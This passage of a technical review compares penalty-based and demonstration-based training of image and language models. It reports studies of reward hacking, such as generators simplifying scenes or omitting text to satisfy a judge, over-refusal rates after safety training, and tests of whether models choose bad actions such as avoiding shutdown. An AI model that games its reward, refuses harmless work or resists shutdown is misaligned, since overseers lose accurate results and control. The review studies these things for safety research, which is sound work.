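where $M$ selects the pixels to count and $N$ is their number. The penalty shows where the image is wrong but not what belongs there. The optional second term, with $\gamma = 0.25$, is the ordinary diffusion loss on real images. Its purpose is to delay the collapse in quality that follows too much penalty training, but where those images show hands, it also demonstrates good ones.

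Wang and colleagues evaluated the generator using scores for human preference and match to the prompt, and the share of images with a detected artifact. None of these measures counts hands, and an image with the hands out of frame could pass the artifact test. The study therefore does not show that penalising bad hands makes a model hide them, a familiar claim that is inferred from the incentive the penalty creates.

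Later work does show simplification under other rewards. In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) trained a model using a reward from an object detector that checked for requested items. The model produced simpler scenes centred on those objects, with less variety and realism. Distorted objects also remained common because the reward did not penalise them.

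They then added a reward for images without artifacts, using about 200 example images to refine the question they put to a vision-language model. With a 1-billion-parameter generator, this improved realism and slightly improved consistency with the prompt in all five training set-ups. That is some evidence against widespread omission, but a picture of a pianist with hidden hands might still count as consistent.

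### Comparing images with the base model's

In *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026) check directly for such shortcuts. They combine a reward for human preference with one for including everything the prompt requests and another that discourages unrequested additions. When they applied the last reward to every prompt, the model also removed harmless background detail, in one case leaving a flat white field. They now apply it only when the user appears to want strict adherence. This change raised the trained model's win rate against its base model from 60.5% to 64.2% in comparisons judged by an AI model.

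Some changes are hard to recognise in a single image. After training, for example, the model tended to make pictures photorealistic even when the prompt named another style. To detect this, the researchers generate an image from the frozen base model for the same prompt and ask a judge whether the trained model's image is more photorealistic. The judge sees the pair in both orders, to cancel any preference for the first or second image. The researchers check separately for garbled text, which is visible without a comparison.

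If either check finds a problem, the program cancels any positive preference reward:

$$\bar z = z - v\,\max(0, z)$$

where $z$ is the preference reward relative to the batch average, and $v$ is 1 for a flagged image and 0 otherwise. Avoiding the problem earns no bonus. Suppose an attractive image with garbled text has $z = 1.2$, and a dull image without text has $z = -0.5$. If the check added 1 for passing and subtracted 1 for failing, the dull image would win by 0.5 to 0.2, and the model would learn to leave text out. Under the veto, the attractive image scores 0 and the dull one still scores −0.5. An attractive image without text would beat both, so the veto weakens the incentive to omit text but does not remove it.

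Replacing the added reward with the veto raised the win rate from 52.6% to 63.5%, though each result comes from a single training run. The version without the checks won 64.2%, so the checks did not improve the model overall, but they did change its strengths. Clean text accounted for 9% of the wins with the checks and 3% without. Averaging the weights of the two versions gave the highest win rate, 66.0%.

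The comparison with the base model would not detect the hidden hands because it measures only photorealism. The checklist of requested content might also miss them if the prompt mentions a pianist but not the pianist's hands. A developer could ask the judge whether hands visible in the base model's image have disappeared from the new one, but Ban and colleagues did not test this.

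## How the base model limits what penalties achieve

Penalising malformed hands can shift an image generator towards correct ones if it already draws half its hands correctly. This doesn't work for a generator that has never drawn a correct hand, however accurate the detector is, because it has no correct outputs to shift towards. The same limit applies to language models, and a short calculation shows how it arises when training includes a KL penalty.

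### The best policy under a KL penalty

For a single prompt, let $r(y)$ be the reward for reply $y$. Written out in full, expected reward minus the KL penalty is

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\left[r(y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right]$$

Now multiply each base probability by the exponential of its reward over $\beta$, and rescale so that the results add up to one:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_{y} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

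Solving this for $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and substituting it into the objective cancels the rewards and leaves

$$\beta \log Z - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*\big)$$

The first term does not depend on the trained model. The divergence in the second term is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same. The best policy is therefore $\pi^*$, the base model's distribution reweighted by reward.

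For any two replies $a$ and $b$, dividing one probability by the other gives

$$\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi^*(b)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(b)}\; e^{(r(a)-r(b))/\beta}$$

If the two replies have the same reward, the exponential equals one and their ratio is the same as in the base model. A developer who penalises only harmful replies gives all the others the same reward. A larger penalty makes harmful replies rarer, but at the optimum the others keep their original proportions.

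In the painkiller example, a penalty of $3\beta$ on the harmful reply lowers its probability from 0.60 to 0.07. As the penalty grows, the probabilities approach 0.75 for the refusal, 0.20 for the supportive reply and 0.05 for nonsense, the same as with Abdolmaleki and colleagues' KL term. If the developer penalises refusals just as heavily, the probabilities approach 0.80 for the supportive reply and 0.20 for nonsense. The supportive reply remains four times as likely as nonsense, as it was in the base model.

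Adding the same constant to every reward changes nothing, because the ratio depends only on differences in reward. Taking a point from each of the three other replies therefore has the same effect as giving a point to the supportive one. At this optimum, penalties achieve less than rewards only if they miss some of the bad replies.

### A weaker base model

Suppose another base model gives the harmful reply and the refusal just as often, but the supportive reply only once in a thousand times. The table shows the effect of the same two penalties on both models, assuming each penalty is large enough to remove the reply it targets.

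| Reply | Stronger base | Harmful penalised | Refusal penalised too | Weaker base | Harmful penalised | Refusal penalised too |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 0.60 | 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 0 | 0 |
| Refusal | 0.30 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Helpful and safe | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.001 | 0.0025 | 0.01 |
| Nonsense | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.099 | 0.2475 | 0.99 |

With both penalties, the weaker model produces nonsense 99% of the time. A developer who counted only harmful replies and refusals would get the same figures for the two models at every stage.

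Penalising nonsense as well would fix this in theory. Raising the supportive reply's probability to 0.80 by penalising all three alternatives equally requires a penalty of about $3.8\beta$ for the stronger model and $8.3\beta$ for the weaker one. Either is easy to reach if $\beta$ is as small as the 0.001 Anthropic used in 2022.

The harder problem is finding the supportive reply. If training samples eight replies to the prompt, at least one will be supportive 49% of the time with the stronger model and 0.8% of the time with the weaker one. Until a supportive reply appears, training cannot reward it. Penalising the sampled replies may raise its probability a little, but it does the same for other unsampled replies. "Nonsense" also covers an enormous number of different texts, and a classifier would have to recognise all of them as bad.

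A demonstration can teach a reply that the model has not yet produced itself. Six steps of size 1 towards the supportive reply would raise its probability in the weaker model from 0.001 to about 0.60, because a demonstration's gradient is largest when the reply is rare. Methods that rely on the model's own answers share its weaknesses. In D2O, for example, self-generated answers helped only if special instructions had improved them.

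### What the calculation leaves out

The formula's largest omission is generalisation through shared parameters. It treats each prompt separately, but training a network on one prompt also changes its replies to others. A raw model that almost never gives the supportive reply to this message might still write something similar in a story about a crisis line. Training it on ordinary helpful conversations could lead it to reply that way to a suicidal user, even if the data contained no supportive reply to this prompt. The figure of 0.001 would then understate what the model can learn to do.

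Shared parameters can also make penalties do more damage than the formula suggests, because penalising a wrong answer may suppress what that answer has in common with right ones. The training method *ResRL* also addresses this problem.

Training also rarely reaches the optimum. With no KL penalty at all, every distribution that avoids the penalised replies scores equally well, so the model's final distribution depends on the path training takes. As with the single-step gradient, training favours whichever alternative is already common, so the refusal would end with a probability above 0.75.

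Real training does resemble the formula in one respect. Bai and colleagues found that for much of their training, reward rose roughly in line with the square root of the KL divergence from the initial model. For small changes, the reweighted distribution has the same property:

$$\text{gain in reward} \approx \sigma_r \sqrt{2\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$$

where $\sigma_r$ is the standard deviation of the reward across the base model's own replies. If all of those replies score about the same, the model must move a long way for a small gain.

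### Training on wrong answers only

Mathematics allows a much cleaner test of penalties than harmful content does, because a program can check every answer. Zhu and colleagues sampled eight answers to each of the 7,500 training problems in MATH, a collection of competition questions. They trained the model in one run only by penalising wrong answers, and in another only by rewarding right ones. They compared these runs with GRPO and with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, both of which learn from all the answers.

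The measure was Pass@$k$, the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ attempts is correct. Pass@1 shows how reliable the model is. Pass@256 is closer to measuring what it can do at all, since one success in 256 attempts is enough. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the MATH test set and the harder AIME 2025 competition.

| Training | MATH, Pass@1 | MATH, Pass@256 | AIME, Pass@1 | AIME, Pass@256 |
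|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2% | 96.9% | 6.1% | 46.7% |
| Wrong answers only | 75.7% | 96.9% | 10.0% | 53.3% |
| Right answers only | 74.1% | 91.2% | 11.6% | 43.3% |
| PPO | 76.6% | 96.3% | 8.5% | 43.3% |
| GRPO | 76.3% | 95.5% | 10.3% | 50.0% |
| Both, with right answers at a tenth of the weight | 76.6% | 96.7% | 10.6% | 56.7% |

On MATH, penalties alone produced nearly all of the improvement in Pass@1 and left Pass@256 unchanged. The base model could already solve almost every problem given enough attempts, and the penalties made its correct answers more common. Rewarding only correct answers concentrated the model on solutions it had already found, and with more than about eight attempts per problem, it solved fewer problems than the base model. The AIME results at 256 attempts are less certain, because the test has only 30 problems and the gap between 46.7% and 53.3% is two of them.

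The runs differed in their use of a KL penalty as well as in the sign of the feedback. PPO and GRPO included a small KL penalty, while the two one-sided runs had none because they worked better without it. The model trained on wrong answers therefore kept its variety without any explicit penalty for moving away from the base model. This may be partly because training on wrong answers stops changing the model on problems it no longer gets wrong.

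The restraint did not last, and performance declined noticeably after hundreds of updates on wrong answers alone. It did not decline when the researchers also rewarded right answers at a tenth of the usual weight, so even a weak positive signal seems to have stabilised training.

The clearest evidence that the penalties drew on existing ability comes from Qwen3-4B, which has a thinking mode, in which it writes out extended reasoning before answering, and a non-thinking mode. Zhu and colleagues trained and tested the model in non-thinking mode, knowing that it could do much better in thinking mode. In thinking mode, the original model scored 94.5% on MATH at the first attempt and 97.8% within 64 attempts. After training on wrong answers only, the model scored 94.0% and 98.0% in non-thinking mode. GRPO achieved almost the same scores, but rewarding right answers alone did not improve the model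 and made it significantly worse on two of the three tests.

Zhu and colleagues conclude that penalties refine knowledge the model already has rather than introduce entirely new behaviour. In their experiment, the model also cannot avoid the penalty by declining to answer, because declining a mathematics problem gets the same −1 as giving a wrong number. Everything except a correct answer is penalised. A penalty on harmful replies normally does not apply to refusals. The closest equivalent for the painkiller request would be a judge that penalised harmful replies, bare refusals and nonsense alike, which would require it to distinguish good replies from all others.

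### The same penalties on unfamiliar tasks

The main experiments used Qwen models, which are unusually strong at mathematics. Zhu and colleagues later added Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. *Mirage or Method?* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) also reports results for that model, and tests whether the success of penalties depends on how well the base model already does the task.

They trained Llama and Qwen2.5-7B for 300 steps with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, and repeated the training with only right answers or only wrong ones. Besides mathematics, they used logic puzzles, most of which both models nearly always got wrong. The table shows accuracy on MATH500 (a sample of MATH problems), the puzzle collection SynLogic, and a set of cipher puzzles.

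| Model and task | Before training | All answers | Right answers only | Wrong answers only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, MATH500 | 40.8% | 71.0% | 70.3% | 68.7% |
| Qwen, SynLogic | 1.5% | 42.6% | 24.8% | 1.5% |
| Qwen, ciphers | 4.8% | 20.4% | 11.2% | 4.8% |
| Llama, MATH500 | 32.5% | 38.6% | 35.7% | 36.9% |
| Llama, SynLogic | 0.8% | 21.0% | 13.0% | 0.0% |
| Llama, ciphers | 8.4% | 11.6% | 10.8% | 5.2% |

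On mathematics, penalties alone worked about as well as the other methods for both models, although Llama gained little from any of them. On the puzzles, penalties alone produced no improvement, while rewarding the rare right answers produced about 60% of the full improvement on SynLogic. This is as expected from the painkiller example with the weaker base model, because when 98% of answers are wrong, lowering the probability of one wrong answer mostly raises the probability of others.

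The DAPO algorithm may have made the penalties look worse. It scores each answer against the average for its question, so a question that the model always gets wrong provides no training signal. Wu and colleagues report that this was common early in puzzle training. Penalties without this averaging would have applied to those questions, though it isn't clear that they would have led to correct answers.

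Keeping the model's outputs varied did not help either. Training on wrong answers slowed the loss of variety on mathematics, as Zhu and colleagues had found, and outputs also stayed varied on the puzzles. But accuracy on the puzzles remained poor, since variety is useful only if some of the answers are right.

The boundary between familiar and unfamiliar tasks is less sharp than it appears in the table. Wu and colleagues measure familiarity by Pass@$k$, and by that measure they count a set of counterfactual puzzles as familiar to Qwen. Ordinary reinforcement learning raised Qwen's accuracy on these puzzles from 17.2% to 79.6%, but penalties alone raised it only to 36.8%. A base model that can do a task occasionally may still need positive feedback to do it well.

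Rewards assigned at random raised Qwen's MATH500 score from 40.8% to 57.5% but lowered Llama's score. Qwen's increase was more than half of its gain from correct rewards, so much of its improvement on mathematics can come from training that contains no information about which answers are right.

Qwen's training data may also have included the test problems. Given the first 60% of a MATH500 problem, Qwen reproduced the rest word for word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for Llama. Wu and colleagues argue that memorised problems are not the main explanation, because penalties also helped on some puzzles that neither model could reproduce from memory. On one such set, which uses newly defined mathematical operations, Llama's accuracy rose from 60.4% to 67.2% after training on wrong answers only, and to 76.0% after training on all answers.

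### Effects of model size

Larger base models usually have more good behaviour to draw on. When Bai and colleagues applied RLHF to models of different sizes, the small ones became worse at a range of language tests covering general knowledge, reading and common-sense reasoning, a decline they call an "alignment tax". The models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters scored about the same as before when the prompt included worked examples, and without examples they improved on every test except a trivia quiz.

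Bai and colleagues relate this to earlier findings that larger models learn more effectively from fine-tuning and forget much less of what they already know. The results also fit the idea that RLHF mostly selects among behaviours that pretraining has produced, so a small model with few good replies has to change more to earn a high reward. But Bai and colleagues trained on preference pairs, so their results don't show how penalties alone would affect models of different sizes.

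Larger reward models were also better at judging helpfulness and harmlessness at the same time, and their accuracy depended less on the mix of the two kinds of data. A small reward model may learn only that refusals are safe, while a larger one is more likely to learn what makes the supportive reply to the painkiller request better than a refusal.

Bai and colleagues warn that studying alignment only in small models could lead to wrong conclusions about larger ones, and much of the evidence on penalties comes from small models. The model that Yao and colleagues reduced to producing blank space had 1.3 billion parameters, and the models whose refusals fell sharply in Razin and colleagues' experiments had 2 and 8 billion. Larger models might replace a penalised reply with something better, but they might also be better at finding replies that satisfy a flawed judge.

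### Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities

If reinforcement learning only reweights replies the base model can already produce, it can make good replies more common but cannot add new ones. Zhu and colleagues support this view by citing Yue and others (2025), who found that models trained with reinforcement learning outperform their base models on the first attempt but fall behind when both get many attempts. That suggests the training moved the models towards high-scoring answers they could already produce and made them lose some of the others. The MATH results above show the same pattern for PPO and GRPO, whose Pass@256 ended slightly below the base model's.

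Liu and colleagues reply that the apparent limit sometimes results from sampling too few answers. Their 1.5-billion-parameter model had stopped improving after 3,000 training steps with 16 samples per prompt. Further training with 16 samples made it worse at mathematics, but with 512 samples per prompt it continued to improve.

Their argument depends on how often training encounters a rare success. If a correct answer has probability $Q$, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is

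$$1 - (1-Q)^k$$

For the supportive reply in the weaker model, with $Q = 0.001$, the chance of getting it at least once is 1.6% with 16 samples and 40% with 512. Drawing more samples can therefore produce replies that would almost never appear in ordinary training.

This shows that a plateau need not be permanent, but it doesn't show that the model learned to do something its base could never do, because making rare correct answers common would also raise its scores. In Liu and colleagues' own theorem, a penalty takes probability away from wrong tokens, and correct tokens gain it in proportion to the share they already hold. If that share is close to zero, penalising wrong tokens achieves almost nothing.

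The puzzles provide better evidence for new abilities. Qwen went from solving 1.5% of SynLogic to 42.6%, a large gain. When Wu and colleagues trained it on one puzzle at a time, Qwen quickly learned a puzzle that it had solved in only one of 16 initial attempts, and it improved on other puzzles of the same type but not on different types. It had nothing to learn from when every initial attempt at a puzzle failed. Reinforcement learning may need a first success, which the model can then build on to solve similar problems. Repeating this many times could take a model well beyond its initial abilities, although the experiments did not take the process that far.

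Much of the disagreement comes from two meanings of "ability". A softmax gives every reply some probability, so in one sense a base model can already produce any reply, and training can only change how often it does. If ability means doing something reliably, which is the more practical sense, reinforcement learning clearly adds abilities. A user in danger needs a model that reliably gives supportive replies, since one that does so once in a thousand times is no use to them.

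Liu and colleagues used a model with 1.5 billion parameters, and Wu and colleagues used models with 7 and 8 billion, so their results do not show what long training does to the largest models. Wu and colleagues' results are more informative about penalties specifically. On SynLogic, ordinary reinforcement learning produced large gains for both of their models, but penalties alone produced none.

### Demonstrations beyond the model's knowledge

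Demonstrations can introduce a reply that the model would never have produced, but they have a limit of their own. If the reply contains facts the model doesn't know, fine-tuning can teach it to make up facts of the same kind. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, explain this through the loss. When the model cannot connect a question with its answer, it can still lower the loss by predicting the kind of answer that such questions usually have. They call this a "blind guess":

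$$P_{\text{unf}} = \arg\min_{P} \sum_{i \in \text{unfamiliar}} L(P, s_i)$$

Here $s_i$ is the training target or reward function for example $i$, $L$ is the loss, and $P$ is a single distribution over answers that does not depend on the question. After training, the model defaults to this distribution when given another unfamiliar question.

To test this, Kang and colleagues first asked the pretrained model Llama 2 7B each question in a trivia dataset 12 times and counted its wrong answers to measure how unfamiliar the question was. They then fine-tuned three copies of the model. They trained one to give the correct answer to every question, and it gave more wrong answers as new questions became less familiar. They trained another to answer "I don't know" to the unfamiliar questions and to answer the rest correctly, and it said "I don't know" more often as new questions became less familiar.

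The remaining copy was trained to answer "I don't know" just as often, but on questions chosen without regard to familiarity. It then declined unfamiliar questions no more often than familiar ones. The number of cautious demonstrations therefore mattered less than whether they matched the gaps in the model's knowledge.

Reinforcement learning produced the same behaviour. In one version, a correct answer earned 2 points, while a wrong answer or declining lost 3. A random guess on a four-option question averages −1.75 under this scoring, which is better than declining, and the model learned to guess when it lacked the answer. When declining scored 0 instead, it learned to decline. Answering then has a higher expected score than declining only if the chance of being right is above 60%, a threshold similar to KnowRL's.

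A reward model's scores can also be guesses. Kang and colleagues trained reward models to judge whether an answer was correct. If all the unfamiliar examples in the training data were correct, the reward model tended to mark any answer it could not assess as correct. If they were all incorrect, it tended to mark such answers as incorrect. Undeserved high scores did more damage in later training than undeserved low ones, so the researchers built reward models that avoid giving high scores to unfamiliar material. Training with these produced more accurate biographies and plot summaries than training with standard reward models.

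These tests used factual questions and a 2023 model, but safe answers often contain facts too. A demonstration for the painkiller request might state how soon treatment has to begin after an overdose. If the base model has already learned this fact, the example teaches it when to mention it. Otherwise, the example may teach it to give confident time limits even for drugs it has learned nothing about, and a user could wait too long because of one. Asking the base model the question several times before training would show which case applies. If its answers are unreliable, the demonstration's writer can leave out the time limit and tell the user to call a poison centre immediately.

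## Direct comparisons and the argument for prohibitions

Zhu and colleagues found that penalties alone nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on mathematics. *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (Cheng, 2026) uses that result to support a much broader claim, that alignment research should concentrate on what people reject instead of what they prefer. This position paper contains no experiments, so the claim depends on Cheng's reasoning and on other people's results.

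### Cheng's argument

Annotators usually judge which of two responses is better. According to Cheng, the answer depends on who is asking, why, and what they already know, as well as on accuracy, tone, length and safety. The right amount of each of these qualities also depends on the others. He argues that no finite set of comparisons can capture all this, so a model trained on comparisons learns surface features that tend to accompany approval. His main example is sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users whether or not they are right.

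Asking what is wrong with a response is simpler, in his view, because prohibitions have four properties:

- They are discrete: a prohibition either applies to a response or it doesn't.
- They are independent: whether one prohibition applies does not depend on the others.
- They are checkable: a person can verify a violation without knowing everything that people value.
- They are stable: a violation does not stop being one when the context changes.

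Cheng argues from these properties that each new prohibition removes some responses and never readmits any. After enough prohibitions, he argues, any remaining response is approximately acceptable, and the pretrained model's command of language is enough to produce one. He compares this to Karl Popper's philosophy of science, in which one counterexample refutes a general claim but no number of confirming cases can prove it.

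### Whether harm fits the premises

The premises fit harmful content less well than they fit Cheng's simplest examples. The claim that Paris is the capital of Germany is false in every context, and a program can check whether a response follows a requested format.

Information about how many tablets are dangerous is harmful to a suicidal user but useful to a nurse, so a prohibition on giving the number does not hold in every context. The developer could instead prohibit giving it to anyone who may be at risk. That rule holds in every context, but applying it requires judging who is asking and why, which is the difficulty Cheng attributes to preferences.

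Checking outputs against prohibitions is also unreliable. Ouyang and colleagues found that judging potential harm required too much speculation. Even scanners for insecure code miss many vulnerabilities, though the prohibitions they apply are far more precise.

Harm can also vary by degree. A reply about an overdose can include a warning that it is dangerous, then the organ it damages, how quickly the damage occurs, and finally an amount. A developer can draw a line somewhere on that scale, but has to weigh degrees of harm to do so. For this reason, OpenAI's safe-completion reward gives borderline replies intermediate safety scores.

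Prohibitions don't conflict with one another as long as they cover only what a reply contains, because an empty reply satisfies them all. Conflicts can arise when the developer also prohibits omissions. "Do not leave a person in danger without a way to reach help" is phrased as a prohibition, but it requires the reply to contain something. It can therefore conflict with other rules, as when Lunghi and colleagues' scanner prohibited the setting that a web server needed to work.

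### What remains after many prohibitions

Each added prohibition can only shrink the set of permitted replies, which does not necessarily improve it. Suppose 20 of 100 possible replies are good, and a broad set of prohibitions removes 15 of the good replies and 40 of the bad ones. Only 5 of the remaining 45 are good, so the good share has fallen from 20% to 11%.

Perfectly accurate prohibitions on harmful content would still permit an empty reply or "I can't help with that" in response to the painkiller request. Cheng's conclusion therefore holds only if these replies count as acceptable. A developer can also prohibit unhelpful replies, but the checker must then recognise help, which is close to identifying good replies.

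Another difficulty is that a model may need many prohibitions, because rejecting one reply rules out similar ones only if the model generalises from it. Yao and colleagues' model gave almost no probability to the penalised texts but still answered with other harmful text. In Popper's terms, a harmful reply is a counterexample that shows the model is not safe, but it doesn't identify the other replies with the same fault.

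Asking annotators about faults may not remove the bias behind sycophancy, because an annotator who likes agreement could mark disagreement as a fault. When Anthropic asked crowdworkers a question of this kind in 2022, the model learned a different surface feature, evasiveness.

Cheng concedes that helpfulness, creativity and tone "may resist negative specification". He would use prohibitions for safety, factual accuracy and logical consistency, and preferences for the rest. This proposal is more plausible, and it suits cases such as leaked passwords, where the forbidden item is easy to identify and the rest of the answer can stay. It is harder to apply to the painkiller request, where safety includes helping the person as well as withholding the number.

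### The methods he cites

Several methods that Cheng presents as evidence for negative-only training also train the model towards particular outputs. D2O does this with the model's own answers, and NPO worked best alongside supervised training on retained data. Cheng describes Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO), also on his list, as learning from responses labelled "desirable" as well as "undesirable".

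He also cites Yao and colleagues' comparison with RLHF, even though their method produced blank and meaningless replies. He treats Constitutional AI as a template, although it fine-tunes the model on rewritten replies.

Zhu and colleagues' penalties are the best match for his thesis, but they fell on everything except a correct answer.

Cheng predicts that more capable models will write shorter, denser responses and agree less often with false claims, because they have learned more about what to leave out. So far he supports this only with informal observations of existing models. Even clear confirmation would be weak evidence for prohibitions, since more capable models also differ in size and pretraining.

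### Rejecting bad traits and endorsing good ones

One experiment appears to support Cheng. In *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits*, Merzouk, Smyth and colleagues (2026) trained models on 66 short statements from personality questionnaires, none of which mention harmful requests. The models learned to answer statements such as "I insult people" with "I do not agree with this statement." Some variants also learned to agree with statements such as "I love to help others".

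At each step, latent adversarial training searches for a limited change to the model's activations that pushes it toward the wrong answer, then updates the model to give the right answer despite that change. On Qwen3-8B, training this way on the bad traits alone cut compliance with harmful requests to nearly zero, both for direct requests and under five kinds of jailbreak.

To compare the statements, the researchers used the same model and method throughout and selected the checkpoint at which each variant complied with at most 5% of direct harmful requests. The model trained only on statements rejecting bad traits then scored at least 19% higher on a short general-knowledge test than any other variant, including those trained on good traits or on a mixture. One of the mixtures had as many statements as the main set, so the amount of data does not explain that difference.

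However, the experiment does not compare penalties with demonstrations, because both kinds of training use demonstrations. They differ in whether the demonstrated answer rejects something bad or endorses something good. Even a rejection such as "I do not agree with this statement" is a complete target answer that training makes more likely. Merzouk and colleagues suggest that rejection needs a narrower change inside the model and so interferes less with its abilities, but they present this as an untested interpretation.

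The control runs also show that low compliance with harmful requests can be a poor measure of safety. When the researchers reversed every label, so that the model learned to agree that it insults people, compliance eventually fell as well, but the model lost much of its general ability. A damaged model may comply less because it can no longer answer well.

The main version did not refuse everything. It refused 66% of 1,000 harmless prompts that look harmful, compared with 53% for the original Qwen model. A model trained with standard latent adversarial training, which uses thousands of harmful prompts paired with refusals, refused 99%.

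### Near-miss wrong answers

Hamdan and Yuret (2025), in *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?*, found a much larger effect from bad examples, but on multiple-choice questions. They fine-tuned one copy of a model on correct answers and another on an equal number of incorrect ones. Their method, Likra, scores each answer by subtracting the second copy's log-likelihood from the first's:

$$\text{score}(a) = \log \pi_+(a \mid q) - \log \pi_-(a \mid q)$$

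One question asks which substance is a compound, and the options include table salt (correct) and salt water. Suppose the copy trained on correct answers gives table salt a log-likelihood of −1.0 and salt water −0.9, so it slightly prefers the wrong answer. If the other copy gives them −2.5 and −0.8, the scores are 1.5 for table salt and −0.1 for salt water, and Likra chooses correctly.

Mistral-7B answered 60% of a set of school science questions correctly before training, 66% after fine-tuning on correct answers and 81% with Likra. Doubling the number of wrong answers from 64 to 128 added nearly 15 percentage points, whereas doubling the number of right answers usually added less than one. Likra did nearly as well when the untrained base model replaced the copy trained on correct answers, so the gain came mostly from the wrong answers.

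Plausible wrong answers worked best, but even unrelated text paired with the questions raised accuracy to about 70%, possibly because a copy of the model trained on unrelated answers learns to ignore the question. Subtracting that copy's score would then correct for answers that are likely regardless of the question.

Hamdan and Yuret conclude that the wrong answers bring out knowledge the base model already has. This agrees with the finding that penalties work best on familiar tasks, but Likra doesn't penalise anything during training. The second copy imitates wrong answers, and the subtraction happens only when the program compares the available options. The method therefore avoids the question of where lost probability goes, but the researchers note that it can't easily generate text.

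In safety training, near-misses may be more useful for training judges, such as reward models, than generators, because penalising a generator for a near-miss can also suppress the good parts of its reply. For example, a warm, supportive reply that still gives the number of tablets for an overdose would help teach a reward model which details make a reply harmful.

### Three ways to train refusals

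Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, compared training methods on harmful requests themselves. They fine-tuned three pretrained models in three ways. Plain supervised fine-tuning used demonstrated answers. The reasoning version added an explanation, written by GPT-4o, of why each request was safe or harmful. The preference version used odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO), which minimises

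$$-\log p_w \;-\; \lambda \log \sigma\!\left(\log\frac{p_w}{1-p_w} - \log\frac{p_l}{1-p_l}\right)$$

where $p_w$ and $p_l$ are the geometric means of the token probabilities in the preferred and rejected replies. The first term is supervised fine-tuning on the preferred reply, and the second favours it over the rejected one.

The table shows how often each model replied harmfully to two sets of harmful prompts, many of them disguised, and how often it refused XSTest's harmless prompts.

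| Model and training | Harmful replies, WildJailbreak | Harmful replies, StrongREJECT | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, none | 55.5% | 65.5% | 6.0% |
| Llama, supervised | 47.8% | 34.3% | 59.6% |
| Llama, reasoning | 45.3% | 6.7% | 42.8% |
| Llama, preference | 21.8% | 1.2% | 34.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B, none | 59.1% | 72.1% | 0.4% |
| Gemma, supervised | 44.2% | 31.0% | 36.0% |
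| Gemma, reasoning | 38.6% | 7.9% | 0.8% |
| Gemma, preference | 3.4% | 0.0% | 31.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, none | 51.2% | 33.3% | 17.2% |
| Qwen, supervised | 35.3% | 7.4% | 62.4% |
| Qwen, reasoning | 36.6% | 4.3% | 24.0% |
| Qwen, preference | 18.8% | 3.8% | 32.0% |

Preference training produced the fewest harmful replies on both tests for every model. It also caused less over-refusal than plain supervised training, although the difference was within the margin of error for Gemma. Adding explanations reduced over-refusal in all three models and almost eliminated it in Gemma, but Gemma still gave harmful replies to 39% of the WildJailbreak prompts.

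These results suggest that the training method can improve safety while reducing over-refusal, contrary to what Lu and colleagues found. But the training data also differed, since the two supervised versions used 16,000 ordinary prompts and 4,000 safety prompts, while ORPO needed paired responses and used a different set of 11,179 prompts. ORPO may also have reduced some of the model's ability, since Llama answered 28.5% of 200 knowledge questions correctly after ORPO and 35.5% after plain fine-tuning. And because every ORPO update includes a demonstration, the comparison does not measure the effect of penalties alone.

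### Labelling bad text in pretraining

Developers can also change what the model learns during pretraining. *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023) is an early comparison using small models of 124 million parameters. Every method used the same architecture and 3.32 billion training tokens. The researchers measured toxic text, leaked personal information and violations of a Python style guide.

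One method removed the lowest-scoring documents and repeated the others to fill the token budget. Another applied an unlikelihood loss to bad passages and trained normally on good ones. Conditional training kept all the documents and put a marker before each sentence or line to show whether an automatic scorer had rated it good or bad. The researchers then generated text by starting the model from the "good" marker.

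Conditional training lowered the average toxicity score of the model's text from 0.0141 to 0.0011. On each of the three tasks, no other method produced both less unwanted text and output closer to GPT-3's, which the researchers used as a rough measure of ability. Only conditional training achieved this on all three. Filtering reduced violations of the style guide further, but conditional training reduced toxicity more.

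The models are tiny by current standards, and no version added new good documents. The result still suggests that a model can learn from bad text without imitating it, as long as a label distinguishes bad text from good.

### Adding good examples or removing bad ones

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (*Alignment Pretraining*, 2026) compared adding training data with removing it, although they studied stories and discussion about AI systems, not harmful content in general. They trained four models with 6.9 billion parameters, each on about 550 billion tokens. One used ordinary data, and another used data from which a filter had removed most discussion of AI. For the other two, they added synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems behaved either well or badly.

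Each test question described a situation and offered one good and one bad action, such as accepting a shutdown or avoiding it. The researchers had written the synthetic documents to match the questions taken from articles, but not those taken from textbooks. The table shows how often each model chose the bad action before any safety training.

| Pretraining data | Article questions | Textbook questions |
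|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| AI discussion removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples worked far better than removing AI discussion, and doing both worked about as well as only adding good examples. After the same supervised and preference training, and with a prompt that asked for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model trained with good examples chose the bad action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary data. The models with added good examples scored two to four points lower on average across seven tests of ability.

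This is weaker evidence about removing bad examples than it first appears, because the filter removed discussion of AI in general. The filtered model therefore had few examples of good or bad behaviour to learn from. The added documents also targeted the test much more closely, with about 2,800 for each article question. Their effect carried over to the textbook questions, but those had the same two-choice format.

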